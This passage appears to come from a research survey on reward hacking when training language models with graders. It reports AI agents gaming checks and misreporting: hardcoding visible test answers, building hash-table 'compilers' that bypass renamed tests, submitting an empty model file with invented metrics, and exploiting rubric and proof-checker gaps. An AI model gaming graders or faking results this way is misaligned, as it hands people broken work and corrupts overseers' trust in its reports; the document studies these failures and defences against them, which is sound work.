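A grader that requires proofs would still count as hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. For example, one policy might always write a correct program but never a proof, while another submits a proved program half the time and nothing otherwise. The first gives the designer more working programs, but the grader rewards only the second. The grader therefore reverses the designer's ranking without accepting any bad work. So neither theorem establishes that every grader accepts some bad work, and the premise about practical graders has to rest on evidence about particular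 graders.

### Proof checkers as near-exact graders

The strongest counterexample to the argument is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people write mathematical statements and proofs as code. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe its central design choice, a small trusted kernel that checks proofs from untrusted sources. If the kernel works and the statement is fixed, a policy can earn the reward only by submitting a valid proof, not through clever wording or plausible-looking steps.

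The theorem statement has to stay fixed, including the definitions behind it. Zarov and colleagues found a proof-checking environment that recorded only the types of the definitions, so an agent could rewrite their contents and change what the theorem meant without changing its text. For proofs that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI output, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool called comparator, which builds the submission in a sandbox and validates the exported proof outside it. Comparator confirms that the theorem and every definition behind it match a trusted original, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that all the configured kernels accept it. Isolation handles the mechanical exploits, and the grader's checks leave very little room for semantic ones.

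Isolation does leave some semantic exploits. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes a kernel bug that allowed a proof of any statement, including a false one, even under comparator. An independent checker didn't have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that one proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in that checker. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes an account that Kumar had used the kernel bug in a published, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about number sequences. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Because the kernel ran exactly as written, a policy that earned reward through the bug would be using a semantic exploit.

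The larger gap is between the formal statement and what its author meant. Lean can verify that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended one. *AIProver* (2026), which translates research mathematics into Lean, therefore uses Lean to check that the code is type-correct and a judge to decide whether the formal theorem matches the original, with no added assumptions or dropped conditions.

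A policy can exploit that gap by restating the problem as its answer. For example, a policy that must find all real $x$ such that $x^2 = 4$, and then prove its answer correct, can answer "the set of all $x$ such that $x^2 = 4$". Lean accepts this, although it doesn't solve the problem. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that this shortcut causes reward hacking in reinforcement learning. They block it by letting their model propose new answers only if they are integers or decimals.

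Other gaps come from translating problems into Lean. In one problem from Lin and colleagues, the task is to find how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The formal version required only a number that divides 12, so Lean accepted 6 as well as 3. Lin and colleagues flag a statement as wrong when the problem has one answer but Lean accepts two. This check flagged at least 6.1% of the statements from the open-weight translation models they tested and 1.8% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. The true error rates are probably higher, because a wrong statement can also have a single provable answer.

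*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested an agent on translating 227 university-level statements into Lean. The agent's translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two LLM judges accepted them as faithful for only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that real errors accounted for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between these figures. With feedback from Lean, more translations compiled, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the faithfulness check. This looks a lot like Goodhart's law, with successful compilation as the measure.

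Newer models do much better. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed 54 rejected translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, they classified only 4 as translation errors. But nobody was rewarding those models for finding a convenient mistranslation, so the result may not carry over to training. It is safest for people to write and check the statement beforehand, so that a policy cannot introduce mistakes, though it can still exploit any that people missed.

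### Which tasks can take this form

A task suits this kind of grading if someone can write a formal condition that captures what they want, and the policy can supply evidence that a simple program can check. Proving a given theorem is the clearest case. Finding a schedule that meets a list of constraints also qualifies, as does factoring a number, because the grader can multiply the factors and test whether they are prime. Writing a program qualifies if there is a complete specification, but complete specifications are harder to write than they seem. For example, if a specification of sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

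The pytest bug is a harder case. Someone could formalize the requirement that pytest preserve capital letters in Windows file paths, but a good fix must also preserve everything else users rely on, and nobody has written that down. The Qwen team notes that the intent behind real coding tasks may depend on offline discussions, project conventions and maintainers' expectations, and that people often can't state all their expectations until a counterexample reveals an omission. A web page can also run without errors and still look bad. In tasks like these, a proof could cover part of the requirement, and the rest would still depend on tests or judgment.

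### Exploits that exist and exploits that training finds

The argument therefore applies wherever the grader accepts some bad work that the policy could submit, which includes most coding tasks and nearly all open-ended ones. But training can only reinforce a bad submission if the policy makes it, so even where an exploit exists, the policy may not find it in a given training run.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with LLM judges that grade answers to maths problems. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Lyu and colleagues measured how often the policy produced each such pattern before training ($\hat p$) and how often the judge accepted it (its false-positive rate, FPR). With $N$ responses per training step, the expected number of rewards for a pattern is

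$$N \cdot \hat p \cdot \text{FPR},$$

which they call its exposure. With their 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of responses and passes 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step.

The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns to the data used to fine-tune the policy beforehand. Exploitation then took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, which included three controls. The first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure in all 12, but the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. One strict judge accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no run with that judge led to exploitation.

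All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. The trainer divided each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of eight, so a response gets an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one in its group to pass, but only about 0.5 if it is one of six. On hard problems, an accepted fake is often the only success in its group, so the update reinforces it strongly.

These were short runs with a small model that had to find the patterns by chance. A more capable model can work out what a grader is likely to accept and try it deliberately, which raises $\hat p$ without anyone planting anything. But an exploit that is tried frequently doesn't necessarily earn more reward. In the Qwen team's hardened coding environments, 30% of rollouts overfitted to the visible tests, and these passed 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. The comparison is imperfect because harder tasks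 may provoke more overfitting.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) provides evidence that training can find exploits nobody planted. Researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model in a simulated society with regulations. The model was not told to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered real ones that institutions later closed, and did so more completely and precisely than search methods that left the model's parameters unchanged. It may have read about some of these loopholes in pretraining, so the experiment is better evidence that reward brings out known exploits than that it leads to new ones.

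## Solutions fitted to the checks

Code can pass its tests by fitting those particular tests without solving the problem they sample. The policy can often see some of the tests, since developers supply them as examples or as a way to check progress. Even when it can't see any, it may be able to guess which answer would pass most of them.

### From hardcoded cases to disconnected features

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) gave models Python problems with up to three visible tests each. One problem was to find the largest divisor of *n* smaller than *n*. Both visible tests used primes, 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and a model submitted a function that always returned 1. On another problem, a model hard-coded the expected numbers for the two lists in the visible tests and returned 0 for every other list.

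Khalifa and colleagues had previously trained these models on an arithmetic game in which a model could earn reward by rewriting the checking function or the puzzle. An LLM monitor reviewed solutions to HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, that passed the visible tests. For one model, it flagged 4% of these solutions as hacks of this kind before the game training and 41% after. Learning a mechanical exploit in the game apparently made a semantic exploit more common on the Python problems.

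A lookup table extends hardcoding by storing an output for every input the policy has seen. A constant answer requires no stored cases and works when the same answer is usually right across the test suite. Larger systems can also fail less obviously, when each feature works in a test that uses it alone but breaks when a user combines it with another.

Hardcoding leaves traces in the code. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, lists constants that match the tests' expected values and chains of conditions that check for the tests' exact inputs.

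Hiding the graded tests removes most of the reward for hardcoding. In *X-Coder* (2026), a competitive programming project, reviewers read 700 rollouts and found 60 that hardcoded sample cases or guessed a constant. Of those, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct algorithm. Policies may still attempt it, as they did in the Qwen team's hardened environments.

Hiding tests is a form of isolation, so a table of answers to tests that the builders could have hidden is, strictly speaking, a mechanical exploit. The table is a semantic exploit if the task requires those tests to be visible, or if the agent can work out the answers with tools it is allowed to use. Constant answers and disconnected features don't depend on seeing any test.

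### SpecBench

*SpecBench*, which the company Weco AI released in May 2026, measures how far success on visible tests overstates success on the whole task. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a system from a written specification. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel.

The agent can run a visible suite, averaging 59 tests, that checks features one at a time. A held-out suite, averaging 93 tests, checks the same features in combination. For a SQL database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. The specification states that users will combine features, and the reference solution passes both suites, so a program that fully meets the specification should pass both.

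Let $s_{\text{val}}(c)$ be the share of visible tests that a program $c$ passes, and $s_{\text{test}}(c)$ the share of held-out tests. The reward hacking gap is

$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c).$$

A program that passes 90% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 30 percentage points.

The Weco team collected about 2,000 runs with the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, using several models with OpenCode. In each run, an outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve the code. Under some search strategies, the program used each version's visible score to choose which one to build on.

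The most extreme result came from the C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through the machine's own copy of gcc and recorded what each one printed. It stored these outputs in a 2,900-line hash table, keyed by a short fingerprint of each program's source code. Its "compiler" computes the fingerprint of the source code it receives, looks up the recorded output, and emits assembly that prints it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

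Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The outer program discarded it for the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests. Reinforcement learning on that score would also have favoured the table.

The SQL database had a less blatant problem. The agent wrote a separate handler for each kind of clause, and the program passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The handlers had no shared record of the available columns, so when a query joined employees to departments and grouped the result by a department column, the grouping code couldn't find that column.

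Gaps were larger on larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap (the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed) grew by about 27 points (28 in the benchmark's abstract) for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Code size predicts the gap only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.21. The Weco team attributes the growth to interactions between features, which multiply much faster than the features themselves, while the visible tests check only the features.

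More capable models, as ranked by their scores on the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU, had smaller gaps. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weak ones did much worse on the held-out tests. Even the strongest models had some gap. Those models date from early 2026, but newer ones can fail in the same way. In *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 built a web-page layout engine that passed every public test but computed the wrong sizes for floats, which are boxes that text flows around. The public suite had 2 tests of float layout, and the hidden suite had 22.

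Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. An earlier version of the SpecBench study also found a growing gap when agents optimized GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents saw how fast a kernel ran alone, while the researchers also measured how fast a full model trained with it. The share of tasks with an apparent speedup exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100.

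To narrow the gap, the Weco team showed the agent more tests on several tasks, including some that combine features, and left the held-out suite unchanged. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the SQL task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely moved on several others. The team suggests that extra tests help an agent that could already do the work but had no reason to. If combining the features is too hard for the agent, more tests don't help and may give it conflicting demands.

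### Gaming or ordinary incompetence

SpecBench treats any positive gap as reward hacking. That seems too strong if "hacking" means gaming the tests, because the held-out tests are also harder. If an honest programmer gets each feature right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the program passes about 90% of tests that use one feature but only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of tests that need three, which is a 17-point gap without any gaming.

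The Weco team's own reading of the programs supports this, since they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that disconnected features and missed edge cases were much more common. They also say that the SQL agent was not deliberately hacking. The trend with capability fits incompetence better than deliberate exploitation too, because one might expect stronger models to be better at finding exploits, although they may also need them less.

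Another of the team's cases is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 had built a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision, checking its progress with the more than 900 programs in GCC's "torture" test suite. Nobody optimized the compiler for SpecBench, yet it passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and only 83.3% of the held-out ones. It passed over 97% of the tests that combined features in valid programs, but it accepted invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The torture suite contained no tests of this kind. The Weco team counts the 14.5-point gap as reward hacking, with the torture suite as the proxy. It could equally be an omission that no test had exposed during development. Either way, the compiler had never been fitted to SpecBench's visible tests, so a gap between visible and held-out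 scores can't by itself show that a program was fitted to the visible ones.

Small gaps are common in other experiments as well. *hacktrace* (2026) measures the gap between how often models pass the visible tests and how often they pass all tests. The gap was 8 to 25 points in training runs labelled honest and 33 to 98 points in runs labelled as hacking. Only very large gaps are therefore good evidence of hacking.

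Khalifa and colleagues do not count a hidden-test failure alone as hacking. In one of their examples, a model had to add up how long a series of attacks keeps a victim poisoned. Its code handled overlapping attacks wrongly, but it passed the visible tests because none of their attacks overlapped. The code does not refer to the test cases, and they classify the error as an ordinary bug. They use an LLM monitor that reads the code to separate such bugs from hardcoding. The monitor's agreement with human labels ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) makes the same point about SpecBench, contrasting its gap in test outcomes with direct observation of hardcoding or tampering.

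The distinction between bugs and hacks matters less for training, which reinforces either one if it passes the checks. SpecBench's gap is a reasonable measure of how much the visible score overstates the quality of the work, but a poor measure of how often agents game their tests. The gap can also be too low, because it misses faults that neither suite tests for.

### A lookup table that survived rewritten tests

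If a policy can store the answers to known tests, a grader can change the tests. This works only if the changes go deep enough, as Zarov and colleagues found in the Avalon-M1 task of writing a C compiler. The agents had the test programs and gcc in their sandbox because the task needed both. To catch lookup tables, the grader reran each submission on copies of the programs with renamed variables and changed whitespace.

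One agent built a table that ignored these changes. It ran gcc over the available programs and saved the results. To index them, it stripped comments and whitespace from each program, replaced every name with the same placeholder, and hashed what remained. For example, `int total = 3;` and `int x = 3;` both become `int NAME = 3;`, so they lead to the same stored answer. The table matched all 518 perturbed programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest compiler.

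Zarov and colleagues then changed more than the names. They wrote constants in a different form and added redundant parentheses and statements that do nothing. Code such as `int x = (3);` no longer matched, although it means the same as `int x = 3;`, and the table's miss rate rose from 0% to 98.6%.

An agent with a more elaborate table could also strip out redundant parentheses. Rewriting a program doesn't change its outputs, so an agent that learns to undo the rewriting can keep using its stored answers. Zarov and colleagues therefore regard generating new programs for each build as the complete fix. The table doesn't contain the new programs' outputs, however the agent indexes it.

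Caching can also make code appear faster than it is. Multi-step SWE attacked its own graders during development. In a task that required a faster version of a cryptographic library, the attack used a cache that returned stored outputs for repeated inputs. One encryption function appeared to run 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader now changes the input on every timed call. It also checks correctness and speed on different inputs, so outputs saved during the first check can't be reused in the second.

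### Constant answers and chance-corrected scores

New tests don't stop a program from scoring well with a constant answer if they have the same lopsided mix of outcomes as the old ones. A program that printed "error" for every input would score just as well on a new set of WebAssembly modules in which errors were equally common.

Zarov and colleagues also found this weakness in tasks without a simple pass or fail. In some regression tasks, where the program predicts a number, it could score highly by always predicting the average. One chemistry task was to identify the molecules that react to form a given product, and the grader measured how closely the proposed molecules resembled the true ones. Because a product usually resembles its ingredients, submitting the product itself scored 0.67, while genuine attempts that were wrong averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

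For tasks that separate valid items from invalid ones, one of the team's fixes is Youden's $J$. Let $a$ be the share of valid items that the program accepts, and $b$ the share of invalid items that it rejects. Then

$$J = a + b - 1.$$

Suppose a program ignores the items and accepts each with probability $p$. On average it accepts a share $p$ of the valid items and rejects a share $1-p$ of the invalid ones, so

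$$J = p + (1-p) - 1 = 0.$$

This covers always accepting ($p=1$), always rejecting ($p=0$) and flipping a coin ($p=\tfrac12$). The result doesn't depend on how many items are valid.

One Avalon-M1 environment tested cryptographic code and multiplied the two pass rates, $a \times b$. A program that always gives the same answer scores zero because one of its rates is zero. But a program that guesses one answer with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$ scores $p(1-p)$ on average, which is a quarter for a fair coin flip. Zarov and colleagues calculated that a coin-flipping program would have scored about 12,200 in that environment, eight times as much as a partial reference implementation.

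The table compares the rules on a made-up suite in which 93% of the items are invalid, the same imbalance as in the Avalon-M1 graphics-driver task.

| Program | $a$ | $b$ | Share correct | $a \times b$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rejects | 0 | 1 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Always accepts | 1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Partly works | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
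| Works | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The program that always rejects gets a much larger share of answers right than the one that partly works, so training on that share would favour always rejecting over an honest first attempt.

Coin-flipping scores zero only on average, so the grader has to keep negative scores. In a group with one valid and one invalid item, a coin-flipping program gets both right a quarter of the time ($J=1$), gets both wrong a quarter of the time ($J=-1$), and otherwise scores 0, for an average of zero. If the grader rounds negative scores up to zero, the average rises to a quarter, and guessing is rewarded again.

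Tasks without two classes need other corrections. For regression, Zarov and colleagues set zero on the scale to the trivial baseline's score. They also run their graders on stub programs, such as ones that always pass, always fail or print nothing, and check that each scores about zero. The web-layout grader in Multi-step SWE gives credit for an element only if all its layout values are right, because the value "display: block" is correct for most elements on a page.

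### Fresh tests and rare faults

Chance correction doesn't help with a program that works on nearly every input. Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction $q$ of inputs, and the grader draws $n$ test inputs at random from the same population. Each test has a chance of $1-q$ of missing the fault. If the draws are independent, the chance that the program passes all of them is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ chance of passing 100 tests and a $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$ chance of passing 300.

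The same formula shows why a few fresh tests are enough to catch a lookup table. A table fails on almost every new input, so $q$ is close to 1. At the Avalon-M1 table's 98.6% miss rate on the deeper rewrites, the chance of passing two tests is $0.014^2$, or about 1 in 5,000. Reducing an almost-correct program's chance of passing to 5% takes about $3/q$ tests, which is about 3,000 for a fault that affects one input in a thousand.

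A policy in training also gets several tries. Suppose 16 rollouts on a task each contain a different fault that affects 1% of inputs, and each is run on its own 300 random tests. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.951^{16}$, or about 55%. Giving credit for each test passed is no safer, because a program with a 1% fault gets 99% of the full reward on average.

The formula also assumes that the tests come from the inputs that matter. The C compiler that Claude built under supervision accepted invalid programs. A generator that produces only valid programs would never reveal this, so the relevant $q$ for that generator is zero. To test rare or neglected cases, someone has to suspect that they exist and aim tests at them.

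Fresh tests also need correct expected outputs. For a compiler task, gcc can provide them, but few ordinary bug fixes come with a second program that already behaves correctly.

### Held-out tests against LLM judges

Reading the code is an alternative to running more tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared the two approaches on 154 hard programming-contest problems. The researchers gave Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI a folder with the problem, most of its tests and the script that runs them. The agents could edit all of these files, so mechanical exploits were possible too. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They also showed LLM judges the problem and the final code, and asked whether the solution was a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. A heuristic here is a partial method that happens to work on many of the tests, such as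 one that solves small inputs by brute force and returns 0 for large ones.

The three agents produced 14 submissions that passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Human review found that 7 were hacks, 3 were heuristics, and 4 were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. Treating every held-out failure as a hack would have been wrong in half the cases, or in 4 of the 14 if heuristics also count as hacks.

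Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed both the visible and the held-out tests without solving the problem in general, because the tests covered the problem poorly. Holding out tests at random can't fix this, since the held-out tests come from the same collection and miss the same cases.

The judges did better on the 145 problems with sound tests. Gabor and colleagues scored seven judges on the submissions from Codex and Claude Code. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, and GPT-5 made one, flagging a legitimate solution as a heuristic. Adding held-out tests improved detection very little. However, only 12 of the 308 submissions were positive cases. People reviewed only the submissions that some method had flagged, plus a few spot checks, so a hack that every method missed would not appear in these error rates unless a spot check caught it. Contest solutions are also short,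 and Gabor and colleagues point to earlier work in which judges did substantially worse on patches to real repositories.

The remaining nine problems had faulty tests, which either accepted only one of several valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. Codex hardcoded test cases on four of these nine, compared with one of the 145 others. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference makes sense because hardcoding may be the only way to pass a test that rejects correct work. Such tests can therefore encourage the policy to look for ways to get incorrect work accepted. The judges were also less reliable on these problems, partly because it was unclear what should count as a hack.

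Held-out tests usually cost less than a judge, and persuasive text in a submission can't raise the score. No outright hack of a sound problem got a wrong solution through all the tests, so Gabor and colleagues suggest using held-out tests as a first filter in large studies and having a judge read the submissions they flag. This approach would miss heuristics that pass every test.

More tests of the same kind may also fail to check what the user asked for. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) reports an experiment at Microsoft in which two coding agents had to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library in a different web framework. Because a library does nothing visible until an application uses it, a suite of 222 browser tests checked the library's behaviour through a demo application. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the tests as they worked,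 but they could see only the tests' names and results.

In seven of those 12 runs, the agent put at least some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo and left the corresponding library code unused or missing. All seven scored 221 or 222. To confirm this, Ma and colleagues replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. In one of the seven runs, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed after they had replaced the library's resizing code. In a run whose demo used its library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail. The six runs without access to the tests produced real but incomplete libraries, which scored between 148 and 189.

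Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating, because the tests were accurate and their source was hidden. A grader that rewarded the test score would still accept work without the library that the user requested. New tests of the table's behaviour would not expose the problem, because the demo behaves correctly. Someone would have to check how the code is put together to find that the library is missing.

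## Work that meets the requirements only on the surface

In the Microsoft experiment, demos passed every test even though part of the library the user had asked for was missing. The same can happen whenever a grader works through a list of requirements, because the items are usually only signs of what the designer wants. A table of accuracy figures is a sign that someone trained and tested a model, and a list of references is a sign that someone read them. Superficial compliance means producing every listed sign without the thing it was supposed to indicate.

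Superficial compliance differs from fitting known test cases. Tests with new inputs expose a lookup table, but an empty file passes the check "does this file exist?" however often the grader repeats it. It also differs from persuading a biased judge to answer a question wrongly, because a superficially compliant submission can get full marks from a judge that answers every question on the list correctly. A better judge therefore doesn't help unless someone also changes the questions.

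### Invented metrics and an empty model file

A clear example comes from Thaman's benchmark, where DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a model but submitted an empty model file. The submission checker never opened that file. In the accompanying report, it looked only for decimal numbers for precision (how many of the model's positive predictions are right), recall (how many of the actual positives it finds) and F1, which combines the two.

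In Thaman's reconstruction of such a run, the agent skips the training and reports a precision of 0.847, a recall of 0.812 and an F1 of 0.829. With $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall, the definition of F1 gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.847 \times 0.812}{0.847 + 0.812} \approx 0.829,$$

so the invented numbers even agree with one another. A stricter check of the report's form, arithmetic included, would still have accepted them.

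The grader exposes the fake by recomputing the result. It loads the model, runs it on data the agent has never seen, calculates the three figures, and compares them with the report. An empty file doesn't load. If the agent had trained a poor model and claimed good results, the file would load but the figures wouldn't match. Where one task builds on another, Thaman's grader also recomputes the intermediate results, so a forged file in the right format fails there too.

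This works only if the right answer follows from material that the grader has. The same benchmark includes an auditor's report in which the grader recomputes the required numbers but has nothing to compare the explanations with. In another of Thaman's reconstructions, the agent has to find the themes in 2.3 gigabytes of customer-support data and list each with a count and a summary. The format requires at least one entry, so the agent reads no tickets and submits a single entry with the theme "general", a count of 1 and the summary "Various." A grader could reject that entry, but it has no single correct list of themes to check a more convincing fake against. Medical advice and literature reviews have the same problem.

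### Grader errors and missing criteria

For tasks like these, developers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that an LLM judge checks. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) reproduces a rubric for a question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a childhood injury. One of the rubric's 16 criteria requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, although two more require a short answer that sticks to the age range. No criterion penalizes a false statement elsewhere in the answer.

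A response can earn undeserved reward from a rubric in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the response may meet every criterion and still be bad in a way that none of them covers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions, with rewards from either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded the responses but did not affect training.

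To isolate grader error, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the questions, responses and rubrics the same and changed only the judge. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit. Let $N_k = 1$ if criterion $k$ is newly credited, and $J_k = 1$ if all three panel judges reject it. The exploitation rate, summed over all questions, is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

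This is a conservative measure, because a single panel judge can clear a criterion.

| Training grader | Agreement with panel before training (medicine / science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% / 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on most criteria when it graded the untrained model. By the end of training, the panel disagreed with most of the new credit GPT-4o-mini gave. On HealthBench, an outside test with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader kept improving.

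The grading errors look a lot like credit for superficial compliance. Of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, 36% had several parts, of which the response met only some. In another 35%, the grader treated something unstated as stated. In the remaining 29%, it matched the response to the criterion too loosely, for instance by accepting a mention of the right topic in place of a specific claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

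Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judges. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrank as the panel's scores rose, and under the weak grader it stopped shrinking roughly when those scores peaked. The measure can't reveal a fault in the rubric, though, because it is defined by the rubric.

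To find out what the rubrics omitted, the researchers also had the panel compare answers without them. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

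A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or that forbid something. This imbalance is hard to avoid because it is much easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer can mislead. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its rate on the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

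Mahmoud and colleagues did not test a rebalanced rubric, so this explanation rests on a correlation. The panel judges may also have their own preferences. The largest drop was in conciseness, which a reader who wants a thorough answer might not mind. The drop in factual correctness is harder to excuse, although longer answers contain more claims, so they can contain more errors even if each claim is as reliable as before.

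### Making rubrics harder to exploit

Rubric Dropout keeps the rubric's wording but drops a random fraction $f$ of its criteria at each training step. It drops the same criteria for every rollout on a question so that their rewards stay comparable. A policy may learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary because that satisfies "well-organized" on any question. With dropout, this trick earns reward only when the trainer keeps that criterion.

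On average, the incentive hardly changes. Let $u_i$ be the amount by which rollout $i$'s weighted score exceeds the average of its group. If each criterion stays with probability $1-f$, the expected value of this lead under dropout is $(1-f)u_i$, and the trainer's usual rescaling of rewards roughly cancels the common factor. But dropout also adds noise with variance

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_{k,i}^2,$$

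where $\delta_{k,i}$ is the rollout's result on criterion $k$ minus the group's average result. The noise is greatest for a rollout that owes its lead to a single heavy criterion, so training should reinforce narrow tricks less reliably than broad improvements. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established it.

They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score answers to a separate set of questions. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average Sonnet score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores barely changed, so dropout mostly slows the decline. The science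 score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout, and GPT-4o-mini still credited about 30% of all criteria that Sonnet then rejected. At 60% dropout, the medical score was worse than with no dropout.

Nearly all these results come from single runs. The largest medical gain was 3.0 points, from 23.2% to 26.2% with the 4-billion-parameter model, but it did not recur in the only repeat, which used the same dropout setting and scored 23.1%.

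A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria that express the same requirement and drops them together. If the trainer instead drops three such criteria independently, each with probability one half, all three disappear only one time in eight. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement half the time. The reported gains over ordinary dropout range from 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from the same 4-billion-parameter medical setting, where ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in an earlier pair of runs.

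Neither variant can add a criterion that the rubric lacks. The nursemaid's elbow rubric has no item that penalizes false statements, so it still won't penalize them no matter how many items the trainer removes.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing rubric criteria before training starts. In one of their examples, a rubric checks only that the response names Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A criterion can also be too vague, as when a rubric requires a definition of convergence without specifying what the definition must contain.

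The RubricArmor method has one model write a response that meets every criterion in a rubric but contains a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, a repair step revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. On pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, the finished rubrics scored the better response higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. On one benchmark, the rubrics grew only slightly, from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on average. Writing out the bad response improved accuracy, which was only 71.7% when the first model merely described possible defects.

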